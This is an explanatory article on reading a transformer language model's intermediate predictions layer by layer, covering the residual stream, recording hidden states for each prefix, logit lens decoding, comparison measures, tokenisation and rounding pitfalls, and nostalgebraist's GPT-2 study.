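# Reading a transformer's predictions at each layer from snapshots of its intermediate states

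## How a transformer turns a prefix into a prediction

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. It has a stack of layers, usually several dozen, and each layer revises the numerical vectors it receives from the one below. Researchers with access to the model's internals can record the vectors after every layer and translate each into a ranked list of words, which gives a rough view of the prediction at that layer. This is part of interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

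Given the text "The Colosseum is in the city of", a competent model's top prediction is "Rome". Most of what follows uses this example, which comes from *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). *PatchLens* presents a browser tool that lets non-experts look at a model's intermediate states.

### Tokens, prefixes and embeddings

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. Tokens are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Common words usually have their own token, and the tokenizer splits rarer ones into several. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum", as Lincroft and colleagues point out. GPT-2, the OpenAI model used in much of the early work in this area, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020). Vocabularies have grown since.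 Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a running catalogue of open models, lists 248,320 tokens for a current model built on Qwen3.8-27B.

A prefix is the first t tokens of a text, and the model produces a probability distribution over token t+1. A token can be a fragment of a word, so a prefix can end in the middle of a word. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each token based on the tokens before it. To generate more than one token, a program chooses a token from the distribution, appends it to the prefix, and runs the model again.

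Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, called its embedding, which the model learned in training. In the largest GPT-2 this vector has 1,600 coordinates. The model looks up the embedding of each token in the prefix to get one starting vector per position, h_0. Depending on its design, the model includes information about each token's position in h_0 or adds it later, inside the layers.

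### What a layer does

A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. In the example, the model predicts "Rome" at the last position, whose embedding encodes only the word "of", so attention has to bring in any information about the Colosseum from earlier positions.

Attention uses several units, called heads, that operate in parallel. At position t, a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from each available position. Positions whose keys match the query better receive larger weights, and the weights add up to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the values, and adds the result to the vector at position t. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full equations.

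A causal mask sets the attention weight of every later position to zero, so position t receives information only from positions 1 to t. Without the mask, training would be pointless because the model could copy the token it is supposed to predict from one position to the right. The mask also makes prefix-by-prefix analysis possible, because the vector at the third position is the same whether the text ends there or continues for another thousand tokens.

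The second part of the layer, the feed-forward network, processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Ferrando and colleagues summarise a common interpretation in which the first matrix acts as a set of pattern detectors. Each detector that activates adds a fixed vector, stored in the second matrix, scaled by the strength of the activation.

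Both parts add their output to the vector they received and do not replace it. If F_l stands for everything that layer l adds, then

h_l = h_(l-1) + F_l(h_(l-1))

where h_l is the hidden state, the vector that the model holds at one position after layer l. The notation hides one thing. Because of attention, F_l at position t depends on the vectors at earlier positions too. (Papers also differ in their numbering, and some write h_l for the vector that goes into layer l, which shifts every index by one.)

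Applying the equation over and over shows that the last hidden state is a plain sum:

h_L = h_0 + F_1 + F_2 + … + F_L

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it, and that output stays there unless a later layer cancels it. They also observe that the stream at one position often carries information about other tokens. A hidden state can therefore contain more than an early prediction of the next token. In the Colosseum sentence, for example, the hidden states at "Colosseum" must hold whatever the attention heads at "of" will later need.

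### From the last hidden state to probabilities

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Many recent models use the simpler RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Modern transformers also normalise the input to each attention and feed-forward part, but they do not normalise the residual stream itself until the end. With this "pre-norm" arrangement, the residual stream remains the plain sum given above. The original transformer normalised after each addition, so the decoding methods in the following sections fit that design less well.

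The unembedding matrix W_U then turns the normalised vector into scores. It has one row per vocabulary token, and the score of a token, its logit, is the dot product of that row with the vector. Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function makes them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so the whole final step is

p = softmax(W_U norm(h_L))

If the vocabulary contained only "Rome", "Paris" and "London", with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials would be 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

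The model carries out this step at every position, not just the last. The vector at position t starts as the embedding of token t and ends as a prediction of token t+1. In the example, the model's final output at "Colosseum" is a prediction of the next word in the text, "is".

Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers. The embedding would go straight to the unembedding matrix, so the prediction could depend only on the current token. The best such a model could do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Everything beyond those pair statistics has to come from the terms that the layers add.

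### Snapshots, readouts and prediction trajectories

A snapshot is the set of hidden states recorded at every layer for one prefix. The states at the prefix's last position matter most for next-token prediction because the output comes from that position. In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and 1,600 coordinates per state, the last-position states contain 76,800 numbers per prefix.

The phrase "model snapshot" more often means a checkpoint, a copy of a model's weights saved at some point in training. Here, a snapshot is a layer-by-layer record of a trained model's computation on one prefix, with its weights fixed. *Understanding the role of FFNs in driving multilingual behavior in LLMs* (Bhattacharya and Bojar, 2024) uses the term in roughly this way for intermediate representations collected one prefix at a time, but keeps only the feed-forward parts of each layer. *Unveiling Multilinguality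 in Transformer Models* (Bhattacharya and Bojar, 2023) had already used the same kind of recording without giving it a special name.

Snapshots serve a simple question: what would the model answer if it stopped at this layer? The sum makes the question more exact. For any layer l,

h_L = h_l + (everything that layers l+1 to L add)

and stopping at layer l means doing without the part in brackets. Since h_l has as many coordinates as h_L, nothing prevents a researcher from passing it through the final normalisation and W_U as it stands, a method that goes by the name of logit lens. The output is then the model's prediction on the assumption that nothing more enters the residual stream, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) puts it. Other methods estimate the missing part in some way before they decode. Whatever the method, the distribution or ranking over tokens that comes out is a readout,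 and the readouts for one prefix from the first layer to the last form its prediction trajectory. That last term comes from Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, who applied it to sequences of full probability distributions.

It is less clear whether the model has an "answer" at layer l. In normal operation it never stops there, and its training doesn't reward it for having a usable prediction at an intermediate layer. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) calls the notion of an intermediate prediction "nebulous". A decoder with no training of its own may miss predictions that are there, while a trained one may find predictions that the model never made. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) distinguishes two properties of a hidden state: how close it already is to a form from which the output step can read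 the answer, and what it would become after further processing. These can differ, and decoders vary in which one they measure.

In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower, and the readout at the word "Tower" after layer 20 ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Neither is a sensible continuation there, since the next word is "is". The most likely explanation is that the hidden state holds facts about the tower for later positions to use, and the readout can show those facts only as tokens.

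The definition of a snapshot also assumes one vector per position after each layer, which some recent models don't have. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open model, describes several parallel residual streams with learned matrices that mix them. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) observe in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability methods assume a single stream. They trained a small model with four streams, set two of them to zero at a time and then restored one of the two. On average across layers, the restored stream undid between 58% and 84% of the damage to the output, depending on the pair. A researcher who recorded only one stream would therefore miss a good deal, and the choice of stream would matter.

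Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, also departs from the standard design. According to Kimi (2026), it uses attention residuals, in which learned weights determine how much of each earlier output a layer receives. In the standard design, a layer receives a fixed sum in which every earlier output counts equally (*Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, 2026). Other models run some layers more than once. According to Raschka's catalogue, GLM-5.4 has 78 distinct layers but runs 28 of them twice, for 106 steps in all, so "the hidden state after layer 30" refers to two different vectors. Most research on readouts concerns models with the simple sum, which are also the models the equations above describe.

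### Measures for comparing readouts

Four quantities recur in work on prediction trajectories. Below, q is the readout at some layer and p is the model's final distribution. With base-2 logarithms, the last three quantities are in bits.

- Rank is the place of a given token when q is sorted from most to least probable. The token may be the model's own final choice or the word that really comes next, and papers need to specify which.
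- Surprisal is −log q(w), the negative logarithm of the probability that the readout gives to the word w that occurs.
- Entropy is −Σ q(v) log q(v), summed over the vocabulary. It measures how spread out the readout is, from zero when one token has all the probability to about 15.6 bits when all of GPT-2's tokens are equally likely.
- KL divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)), measures how far the readout is from the final distribution, and it is zero when the two are equal.

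These measures can disagree. In the toy vocabulary, the final probabilities were 0.67 for "Rome", 0.24 for "Paris" and 0.09 for "London". A readout halfway up might instead give "Paris" 0.95, "Rome" 0.04 and "London" 0.01. This readout is nearly right by rank, since "Rome" is second, but its surprisal for "Rome" is 4.6 bits, far above the final 0.6. Its entropy is only 0.3 bits, compared with 1.2 for the final distribution, so it is more confident than the final prediction despite being wrong. An analysis that treated low entropy as a sign that the model had settled on its answer would be wrong here.

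KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. In the toy case, KL(p‖q) is 2.5 bits and KL(q‖p) is 1.7. This difference affected one of the first findings in the field. When *interpreting GPT* measured each layer's readout against GPT-2's final output, it reported an abrupt jump between the input and the first layer, followed by a smooth approach to the answer. Commenters objected that KL divergence is not a distance and suggested measuring against the input instead. The jump was still there in the new plots, but it was far smaller.

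Surprisal measures how poorly a layer predicts the token that actually follows, so computing it doesn't require the model's final distribution. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) computes it at every layer to find out which tokens the model predicts well in early layers and which need all the layers. Psycholinguists use surprisal from a model's final output to predict how long people spend reading each word.

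## Recording a snapshot for every prefix of a sentence

To compute these measures across a whole sentence, a researcher needs a snapshot for each of its prefixes. The procedure is short:

1. Tokenise the whole sentence once, and add a start token if the model expects one.
2. Run the model on the resulting list of tokens, without generating any new text.
3. Save the vector at every position, once after the embedding step and once after each layer.
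4. Decode each saved vector into a readout. (The next section gives the formulas.)
5. Arrange the readouts in a grid, with one row per layer and one column per position.

Step 3 usually relies on hooks, which are small functions that the software calls whenever a chosen part of the model finishes. A hook can copy that part's output without changing it. If the last saved vector comes from after the final normalisation, normalising it again would distort the readout, so it helps to check where the vector was saved.

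"The cat sat on the mat" is six tokens, without a start token. A 12-layer model has 13 states at each position, the embedding plus one per layer, so the grid holds 6 × 13 = 78 states. If each state has 768 coordinates, as in the smallest GPT-2, that makes 59,904 numbers. Decoding all 78 states over GPT-2's vocabulary produces about 3.9 million probabilities, roughly 65 times as many, so it makes sense to store the states and decode them when needed.

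### Why one pass is enough

Bhattacharya and Bojar fed their models each prefix of a sentence separately. In one example, "Elementary, my dear Watson.", they removed the comma, and the tokenizer split the rest into "Elementar", "y", "my", "de", "ar", "Watson" and the full stop. They cut only at the ends of words and list four prefixes, which end in "y", "ar", "Watson" and the full stop. For each prefix and layer, they saved a table with one row per token. For most analyses they kept only the last row, which they assumed bears most directly on the next word.

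In a model with a causal mask, a single pass over the full sentence gives the same last rows as a separate pass over each prefix. The embedding of "sat" depends only on that token and its position. After layer 1, the state at "sat" depends on the embeddings of "The", "cat" and "sat", because the mask blocks everything to the right. After layer 2, it depends on the layer-1 states at those three positions, none of which depends on later tokens. In general, if every state at layer l−1 depends only on tokens up to its own position, so does every state at layer l.

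Running each prefix separately processes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 token positions, compared with six in a single pass over the whole sentence. The separate runs produce 273 vectors, of which only 78 are distinct. A text of n tokens requires n(n+1)/2 positions, so 1,000 tokens means processing 500,500 positions instead of 1,000. Programs that generate text avoid most of this repetition with a key-value cache, which stores the keys and values from earlier positions so that each longer prefix requires work only on its newest token.

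### When separate prefixes give different results

Encoders such as BERT have no causal mask, so the state at "sat" in the full sentence can contain information from "mat". Each prefix therefore has to be run separately, for a total of 21 positions. Even then, the readout would mean something different, because BERT is trained mainly to fill in hidden tokens rather than to continue a text.

When the argument above fails for a causal model, the usual cause is tokenisation. The argument concerns lists of tokens, and it can fail if someone cuts the text itself and tokenises each piece separately. *SuperBPE* (2025) has a toy example with training texts "AA", "AB" and "BB" in equal numbers, and a tokeniser that merges "AB" into one token. Half of the texts that start with the letter A continue with B. But the token B never follows the token A in training, so a model given "A" learns to predict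 another A every time.

*Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in real models. Given "natural language processin", Llama 3.2 1B assigns "g" a probability of only 0.002. The model's vocabulary has a single token for "processing", so in training "g" hardly ever followed the tokens "process" and "in". A researcher who saw this prefix in a grid might conclude that the model had failed to recognise an obvious word.

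A space at the end of a prefix causes similar trouble. The token for an English word usually includes the space before it, so the expected token after "The cat" is " sat". If the prefix already ends in a space, that token no longer fits. In a pilot study of PatchLens, two users lost confidence in the tool after prompts with trailing spaces gave misleading output, and Lincroft and colleagues changed the software to clean up the spaces.

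For English, cutting at the end of a word and leaving off the space is enough. Other kinds of text are harder because a word boundary can fall inside a token. Xu and colleagues found that this happened at 14% to 25% of word boundaries in Chinese Wikipedia, depending on the tokenizer, and at 3% to 38% in German, where they also counted the joints within compound words. In code, more than half of the boundaries after punctuation marks fell inside a token with every tokenizer except Gemma's. They then asked models to repeat a sentence and supplied the beginning of the answer, cut at a boundary inside a token. The models typically gave the right continuation about a thousandth of the probability it received when the cut fell between tokens, and larger models did no better.

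Tokenising the whole sentence first, as in step 1, avoids the problem, but a word that shares a token with its neighbour then has no readout of its own. A word that spans several tokens has several columns, and its surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals.

#### Start tokens and chat templates

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *What Makes Position Zero Special?* that Llama and Mistral models use a special token at the start of every text, while Qwen and Pythia models do not. In the example, a start token adds a seventh column and brings the total to 91 states. It also gives "The" a prefix, so the model makes a prediction for that word too.

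Every later position can attend to the start token, so leaving it out can alter the whole grid. The effect depends on the model. In tests on short web texts, removing the token raised Llama-3.1-8B's average loss (mean surprisal per token) from 2.66 to 2.79 but lowered Mistral-7B's from 2.44 to 2.39. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that performance dropped sharply when the token was removed for a model whose training texts always began with it. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) found that the token plays a significant role in Gemma models, though its influence varies with generation and size. The safe choice is to include or omit the token as the model's training did.

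The first column needs separate treatment. Its token can attend only to itself, and in Llama-3.1-8B, even without a start token, the first two layers turn its state into a very long vector that points in nearly the same direction whatever the token is. Decoding removes differences in length but keeps the direction, so for many layers the readouts in that column carry almost no information about the word.

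Chat models are trained on texts that wrap each message in a template of special tokens showing whose turn it is. A sentence inside the template has different tokens before it than the same sentence on its own, so its states differ too. Applying the template to each prefix separately is worse, because the template closes the user's message and opens the reply. The readout at the last position then predicts the first word of a reply to "The cat sat", not the word after "sat". A researcher interested in the sentence itself can apply the template once, to the whole sentence, and use the columns inside the message. *SuperBPE* notes that templates have the advantage of preventing ordinary tokens from straddling the boundary between a user's text and the reply.

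#### Rounding

Even with identical tokens, the two methods may give slightly different numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example in which (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 evaluates to 0 but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) evaluates to 0.1. When a model runs on a graphics processor, the order depends partly on how many tokens are processed at once. The state at "sat" can therefore differ slightly between a run of three tokens and a run of six.

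Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, measured a closely related difference, between prefixes processed with a key-value cache and prefixes recomputed from scratch. In 16-bit arithmetic the chosen token differed in about 1.1% of cases across three models, and in 32-bit arithmetic it never did. Their headline result is that the two methods generated different texts in all 31,500 pairs of runs. But once one token differs, the two runs no longer have the same prefix, so all later comparisons are between different texts. The prefixes of a fixed sentence can't diverge this way, because the model's output never becomes its input.

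Rounding matters most when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show an example in BF16, a common 16-bit format. In one run "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. A grid that displays only the top token would show a different word for each run, although the distributions are close. Switching to 32-bit arithmetic removed nearly all such variation.

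*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) ranks the attention software and the type of processor as larger sources of discrepancy than the number of texts in a batch or the use of a cache. Grids being compared should therefore come from the same software and hardware. The number format can also cause outright failure. Owen and colleagues point out that some values inside Gemma 3 models exceed the 16-bit FP16 format's limit of about 65,500 and become infinite.

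### Where in a layer to record

Step 3 saves one vector per layer, but each layer makes two additions to the residual stream, which gives four natural places to record. If a_l is the output of attention and f_l the output of the feed-forward network, then

m_l = h_(l-1) + a_l

h_l = m_l + f_l

*LogitLens4LLMs*, a toolkit that Wang (2025) wrote for Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 models, records all four vectors. Because m_l and h_l are states of the residual stream, their readouts show what the model would predict if it stopped there. Readouts of a_l and f_l show only what one part contributes. Prediction trajectories normally use h_l.

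Wang's toolkit builds on code from Panickssery (2023), whose *Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b* compares these recording points in a model with 32 layers. For her main prompt, "The capital of Germany is", the readout of h_l began with "nt", as in "isn't". Words for "city" in other languages appeared around layer 11, and "Berlin" rose from under 1% to 96% between layers 20 and 24.

The attention output at layer 24 consistently decoded to words connected with countries or places, even when neither the prompt nor the likely continuations had anything to do with them. For "Pineapples are a delicious fruit", it pointed to Hawaii, while the model's continuation was about eating them fresh. Someone recording only h_l could easily miss this pattern.

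Panickssery also checked whether the readouts could guide an intervention. The context relevant to the German question first appeared in English at layer 14. When she mixed in attention activations from the words "Croissant, Cheese, Baguette" at that layer, the model wrote that the capital of Germany was the city of Paris. Doing this at layer 13 instead produced "the most popular city in the world". This suggests that the readouts can help identify where to intervene, but the evidence comes from one main prompt and a mixing strength she picked by trial.

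Normalisation brings every vector to a standard length, so a tiny a_l or f_l can decode to probabilities as sharp as those from a large one. *InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) presents a visualisation tool that offers all four recording points and can colour cells by the relative size of a contribution. For the feed-forward network, this is ‖f_l‖ / (‖f_l‖ + ‖m_l‖), where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector.

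Brunello and colleagues applied the method to an error by Mistral-7B-Instruct. Asked to reverse 13843234, the model wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831. The first wrong digit was a 3 that should have been an 8. The readouts of a_l and m_l gave no useful clue, but f_l decoded to "8" in the fourth-last layer. They suggest that the model computed the right digit and then failed to carry it forward. They may be right, but 8 is also one of the digits in the prompt, and a search through many cells for a known answer will sometimes find it by chance. When they inserted an "8" into the hidden state, the model put the 8 and the 3 in the right order but added an extra 3 at the end.

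### How to read the grid

Each column carries the label of its input token, but its readouts concern the token after it:

| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input token | The | cat | sat | on | the | mat |
| Next token | cat | sat | on | the | mat | (end of sentence) |

Column 5, labelled "the", shows how the prediction of "mat" develops from the embedding to layer 12. Column 6 shows what the model predicts after "mat". The plots in *interpreting GPT* show this one-token offset by printing each input token below its column and the correct next token above it. An asterisk marks each position where the model's final top guess was correct, and an outline marks each cell whose top guess matches the final one.

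Other tools use different layouts. PatchLens puts positions in rows and layers in columns. Ecco, an open-source package from *Finding the Words to Say* (Alammar, 2021), labels each column with the token the model generated and shows that token's rank at each layer, so there is no shift to correct for.

Newcomers find these displays hard to read. Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students, most of whom had little or no familiarity with heatmaps. The students were confused that the model makes a prediction at every position, not just at the end. It can also be confusing that a cell may hold only a fragment of a word. One student tried the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw "steward" rank highly in several layers, but the last layer predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

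Most grids print only the top token in each cell and use colour for one more number, such as its logit or probability, which leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. *interpreting GPT* calls the top guess "a reductive window" on the full distribution and adds a second plot with the rank of the model's final choice at each layer. In many cases, that token was near the top by the middle layers, before it reached first place. InTraVisTo can use colour to show entropy, which helps distinguish a clear lead for the top token from a narrow one. Clicking a cell in PatchLens opens a list of its ten highest-ranked tokens. For the Colosseum prompt, the list after layer 40 at "um", the last piece of "Colosseum", includes "Rome" but not the model's final prediction at that position.

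Ecco can also track tokens that the researcher chooses in advance. Alammar gave DistilGPT2, a small model with six layers, the phrase "The keys to the cabinet" and compared the ranks of "is" and "are" as the next word. Only the last layer ranked "are" above "is". A display of top tokens would show this change only if one of the two words came first. In another example, GPT-2 Large wrote "Chile" while listing members of the European Union. In the rank grid, "Chile" was only 43rd in the final layer. Alammar attributes the mistake mainly to the sampling method, which picked a token the model had ranked low.

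## Decoding a snapshot with the model's own output layer

The simplest way to turn a saved state into a readout is to put it through the output step that the model normally applies only to its last state. For the state after layer l, this gives

p_l = softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

where norm and W_U are the model's own final normalisation and unembedding matrix. This is the logit lens. It needs no training and adds only one matrix multiplication per state. At the last layer the formula is identical to the model's real output step, so the last row of the grid always shows the actual prediction.

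At earlier layers the lens makes an assumption, which becomes visible when the full computation is written in terms of h_l:

p = softmax(W_U norm(h_l + F_(l+1) + … + F_L))

Belrose and colleagues define the logit lens as this same expression with every F after layer l set to zero. Setting them to zero is convenient, but unlike a trained decoder, it doesn't estimate what those layers usually add.

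Some descriptions leave out the normalisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the logits as W_U h_l. If the model has a final normalisation, omitting it changes the probabilities. It can also change the ranking, because the learned scale gives some coordinates more weight than others.

### A worked example

A toy model has three words in its vocabulary, two coordinates per state and no normalisation. The prefix is "The cat sat on the". Before the last layer the state is (0.2, 1.0), and the last layer adds (1.8, 0), which makes it (2.0, 1.0). The logits for a state are its dot products with the rows of W_U.

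| | mat | dog | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row of W_U | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Logits before the last layer | 0.2 | 1.0 | −1.2 |
| Probabilities before the last layer | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Logits after the last layer | 2.0 | 1.0 | −3.0 |
| Probabilities after the last layer | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.005 |

Before the last layer, the lens ranks "dog" first, but the model's final answer is "mat". The KL divergence of the final distribution from the earlier readout is 0.62 bits.

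The logit for "dog" is 1.0 in both rows, so the last layer added nothing in the direction of "dog". The word's probability still fell from 0.64 to 0.27, because softmax makes all the probabilities sum to one and the probability of "mat" rose. When a word loses probability from one row of a grid to the next, the layer in between may therefore have left that word's logit unchanged.

Normalisation complicates this further. RMSNorm with no learned scale divides the first state by 0.72 and the second by 1.58. The ranking stays the same in both rows, but the final probabilities become 0.64 for "mat" and 0.34 for "dog". The "dog" logit now falls from 1.39 to 0.63, although the layer still adds nothing in that direction, because the state has grown longer and the model divides it by a larger number. In a real model, each layer's addition rescales everything already in the stream, so the effects of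 separate layers on a logit no longer add up exactly.

### The original study of GPT-2

The name "logit lens" comes from *interpreting GPT*, which nostalgebraist posted on the forum LessWrong in 2020. A commenter later pointed out an earlier paper, *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (Kao, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which had applied BERT's output layer to all of its hidden states a few months before the post. On ordinary sentences with no masked words, the readouts at intermediate layers reproduced more than 80% of the input tokens for most of the BERT-type models tested. GPT-2 predicts the next token, so applying the same technique to it instead shows how a guess about unseen text develops.

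nostalgebraist used the largest GPT-2, with 48 layers, and a passage from the middle of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The abstract is newer than GPT-2, so the model can't have memorised it. The model received all the text before the passage as context. The plots cover 20 consecutive positions and, to save space, skip every other intermediate layer.

In the first plot, each cell shows the top guess. The earliest layers sometimes produce nonsense. Later layers produce words of roughly the right part of speech or register, and then better guesses, though some positions skip a stage. Many early guesses are wrong but sensible. After "GPT-3, an", the readouts include "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", an intermediate layer completes the word as "autoreceptor", and later layers correct it to "autoregressive". After "model with 175", the top guess is "million" in some layers and a comma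 in later ones. The abstract has "billion", so the early guess was arguably closer than the final one.

The rank plot makes the middle layers look better, but all of this evidence comes from one passage, and nostalgebraist selected the most amusing guesses. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, later counted early guesses on random Wikipedia excerpts in four models, including the same GPT-2. The typical early guess was a more common word than "enormous". In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens in the language made up more than 75% of the top guesses after the first layer, compared with about 33% of the final ones. Later layers replaced almost 80% of those early guesses. The pattern in GPT-2 was similar. Gupta and colleagues attribute it to the lack of context in early layers, which makes a common word the safest guess.

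However, they used the tuned lens, a decoder trained to match the model's final output. Such a decoder would itself predict common words whenever a state contained little information about that output. They ran control experiments on the decoder and concluded that the pattern does reflect the states. The exact percentages may still be different for the plain logit lens.

#### Copying a word from earlier in the text

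nostalgebraist also tried texts in which the right answer is a repeat of something earlier. One begins by explaining what people sometimes mean when they say "plasma". A second sentence then starts in the same way and stops just before the word. GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma", but the word reaches the top only in the very last layers, and its rank is poor until then. nostalgebraist found this surprising, since the phrase "when people say" appears word for word in both sentences and a simple rule for continuing repetitions would give the answer.

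A longer loop gave a similar result. When a passage repeated itself exactly, the pattern appeared only in readouts from the upper half of the network, even after several repetitions.

Other copying can be more gradual. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a 12-layer model that receives the sequence A B C A B. The token C may enter the top 20 predictions at layer 6 and climb to first place by the end. They add that the readouts can stay flat until the last few layers for more complex linguistic patterns.

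In the plasma example, GPT-2's attention heads may have found the earlier "plasma" many layers before the word's logit becomes large at the end. The lens would miss this if the heads stored the result in a form that W_U doesn't convert into a large logit.

### Measuring the loss of the input

The third set of plots uses KL divergence and adds the row for the embeddings, which the other plots omit. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so when the lens decodes an embedding, it gives nearly all the probability to the input token. After one layer, the readout no longer resembles the input, and by KL divergence it is already closer to the final output, 47 layers later, than to the input. At first, *interpreting GPT* reported this abrupt jump, but after readers' comments it found the jump to be much smaller when measured from the input.

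Part of the jump came from the choice of measure. KL(final‖layer) grows without limit as the layer's probability for a word that is likely in the final output approaches zero. The embedding's readout gives almost no probability to any word except the input token, so its divergence from the final output went far beyond 30, where nostalgebraist had capped the colour scale.

The replacement measure, KL(input‖layer), is close to the surprisal of the input token at each layer, because the input distribution has nearly all its probability on one token. No value in the new plots reached 30. nostalgebraist published them in an addendum and called the original picture misleading.

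The addendum also tracks the input token's rank in later layers. It often stays in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,257, so the later states still partly resemble the input. How much they resemble it depends on context. For example, the passage contains three commas, and their ranks change very differently across the layers. At the first "plasma" in the copying example, the input token keeps a very high rank, perhaps because the model will use it later.

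nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens so that later positions can copy them. But "G" and "PT" in the abstract are poorly preserved, although this is the first time "GPT" appears in the passage. The guess may still be right for some tokens. It doesn't fit the post's own main example.

### Why the readouts make sense at all

The formula doesn't guarantee a sensible readout at an intermediate layer. nostalgebraist imagines a model that gives the same outputs as GPT-2 but rotates its vectors in every layer before doing anything else. A rotation loses no information, and later layers could compensate for it, but W_U would no longer fit the intermediate states. In the toy model, a quarter turn clockwise takes (0.2, 1.0) to (1.0, −0.2). The lens would then rank "mat" first with probability 0.68, although the state holds the same information as before the rotation,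 when the lens ranked "dog" first.

The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. One is the residual connections, through which each layer adds its output to the vector it received. A layer can leave the vector unchanged by adding zero, but to rotate it, the layer would have to cancel the old vector and write a new one. So the coordinates tend to keep their meaning from layer to layer unless changing them helps the model.

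The other reason is weight decay, a common training penalty that grows with the square of each weight. Suppose a computation requires a total change of 1. If one layer makes the whole change, the penalty is 1² = 1. If four layers each make a quarter of it, the penalty is 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4. Weight decay therefore favours many small steps over one large one, which would explain why the readouts change smoothly. The arithmetic is only a rough guide, because the penalty applies to weights and not directly to changes in the state.

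Kao and colleagues had already doubted whether residual connections were enough to explain their results. BERT-base and BERT-large both have residual connections and layer normalisation, yet the output layer recovered far fewer input tokens from BERT-large, especially in its early layers. They could also insert copies of existing layers without further training and usually still recover most of the input. When they extended ALBERT-large to 50 layers, accuracy was still about 80%. ALBERT is a favourable case, though, because it uses the same weights in every layer, so each layer's output has to be in a form that the same layer can take as input.

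The plain lens also gives poor results on several later models that have residual connections. These connections make a shared set of coordinates likely, but they can't be the whole explanation.

#### The missing middle ground

In nostalgebraist's results, the states' resemblance to the input drops sharply after one layer, which the two reasons would not lead us to expect. If states change gradually, early layers should look like the input, late layers should look like the output, and the change from one to the other should happen somewhere in the middle.

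nostalgebraist considers one way out. Perhaps there is a regular relationship between a token and the words that usually follow it, so that the state stores "plasma" as "the kind of word that comes after plasma". The post then gives two objections. GPT-2's layers don't share weights, so every layer would have to learn this relationship separately. And early readouts should look like naive guesses based on the current token alone. Often they do, but just as often they are odd words such as "Garland".

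A commenter found the jump less mysterious, because the embedding can support a prediction from only one word, while the first layer brings in hundreds of words of context. No later layer adds as much new information. This explains why the first step might be the largest, but it is less clear why the input token should almost disappear from the readout.

The shared matrix probably contributes to this. In GPT-2, one matrix serves as both embedding and unembedding. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared two versions of the open model OLMo-1B, one with a shared matrix and one with separate input and output matrices. They aligned the matrices with the best linear map and measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. The shared matrix had an average similarity of 0.719 with the separate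 output matrix and 0.525 with the separate input matrix. The two versions also had different training data, but the shared matrix was again closer to the output matrix in a second pair of models.

This suggests that a shared matrix mostly suits the output step, so the first layers have to work with embeddings made for another purpose. We would then expect a large change in the first layer. Lopardo and colleagues found that early states in the shared version were harder to translate into the final prediction, even with a trained decoder. At the input layer, the remaining KL divergence was about 9.2 bits, compared with 7.0 bits with separate matrices.

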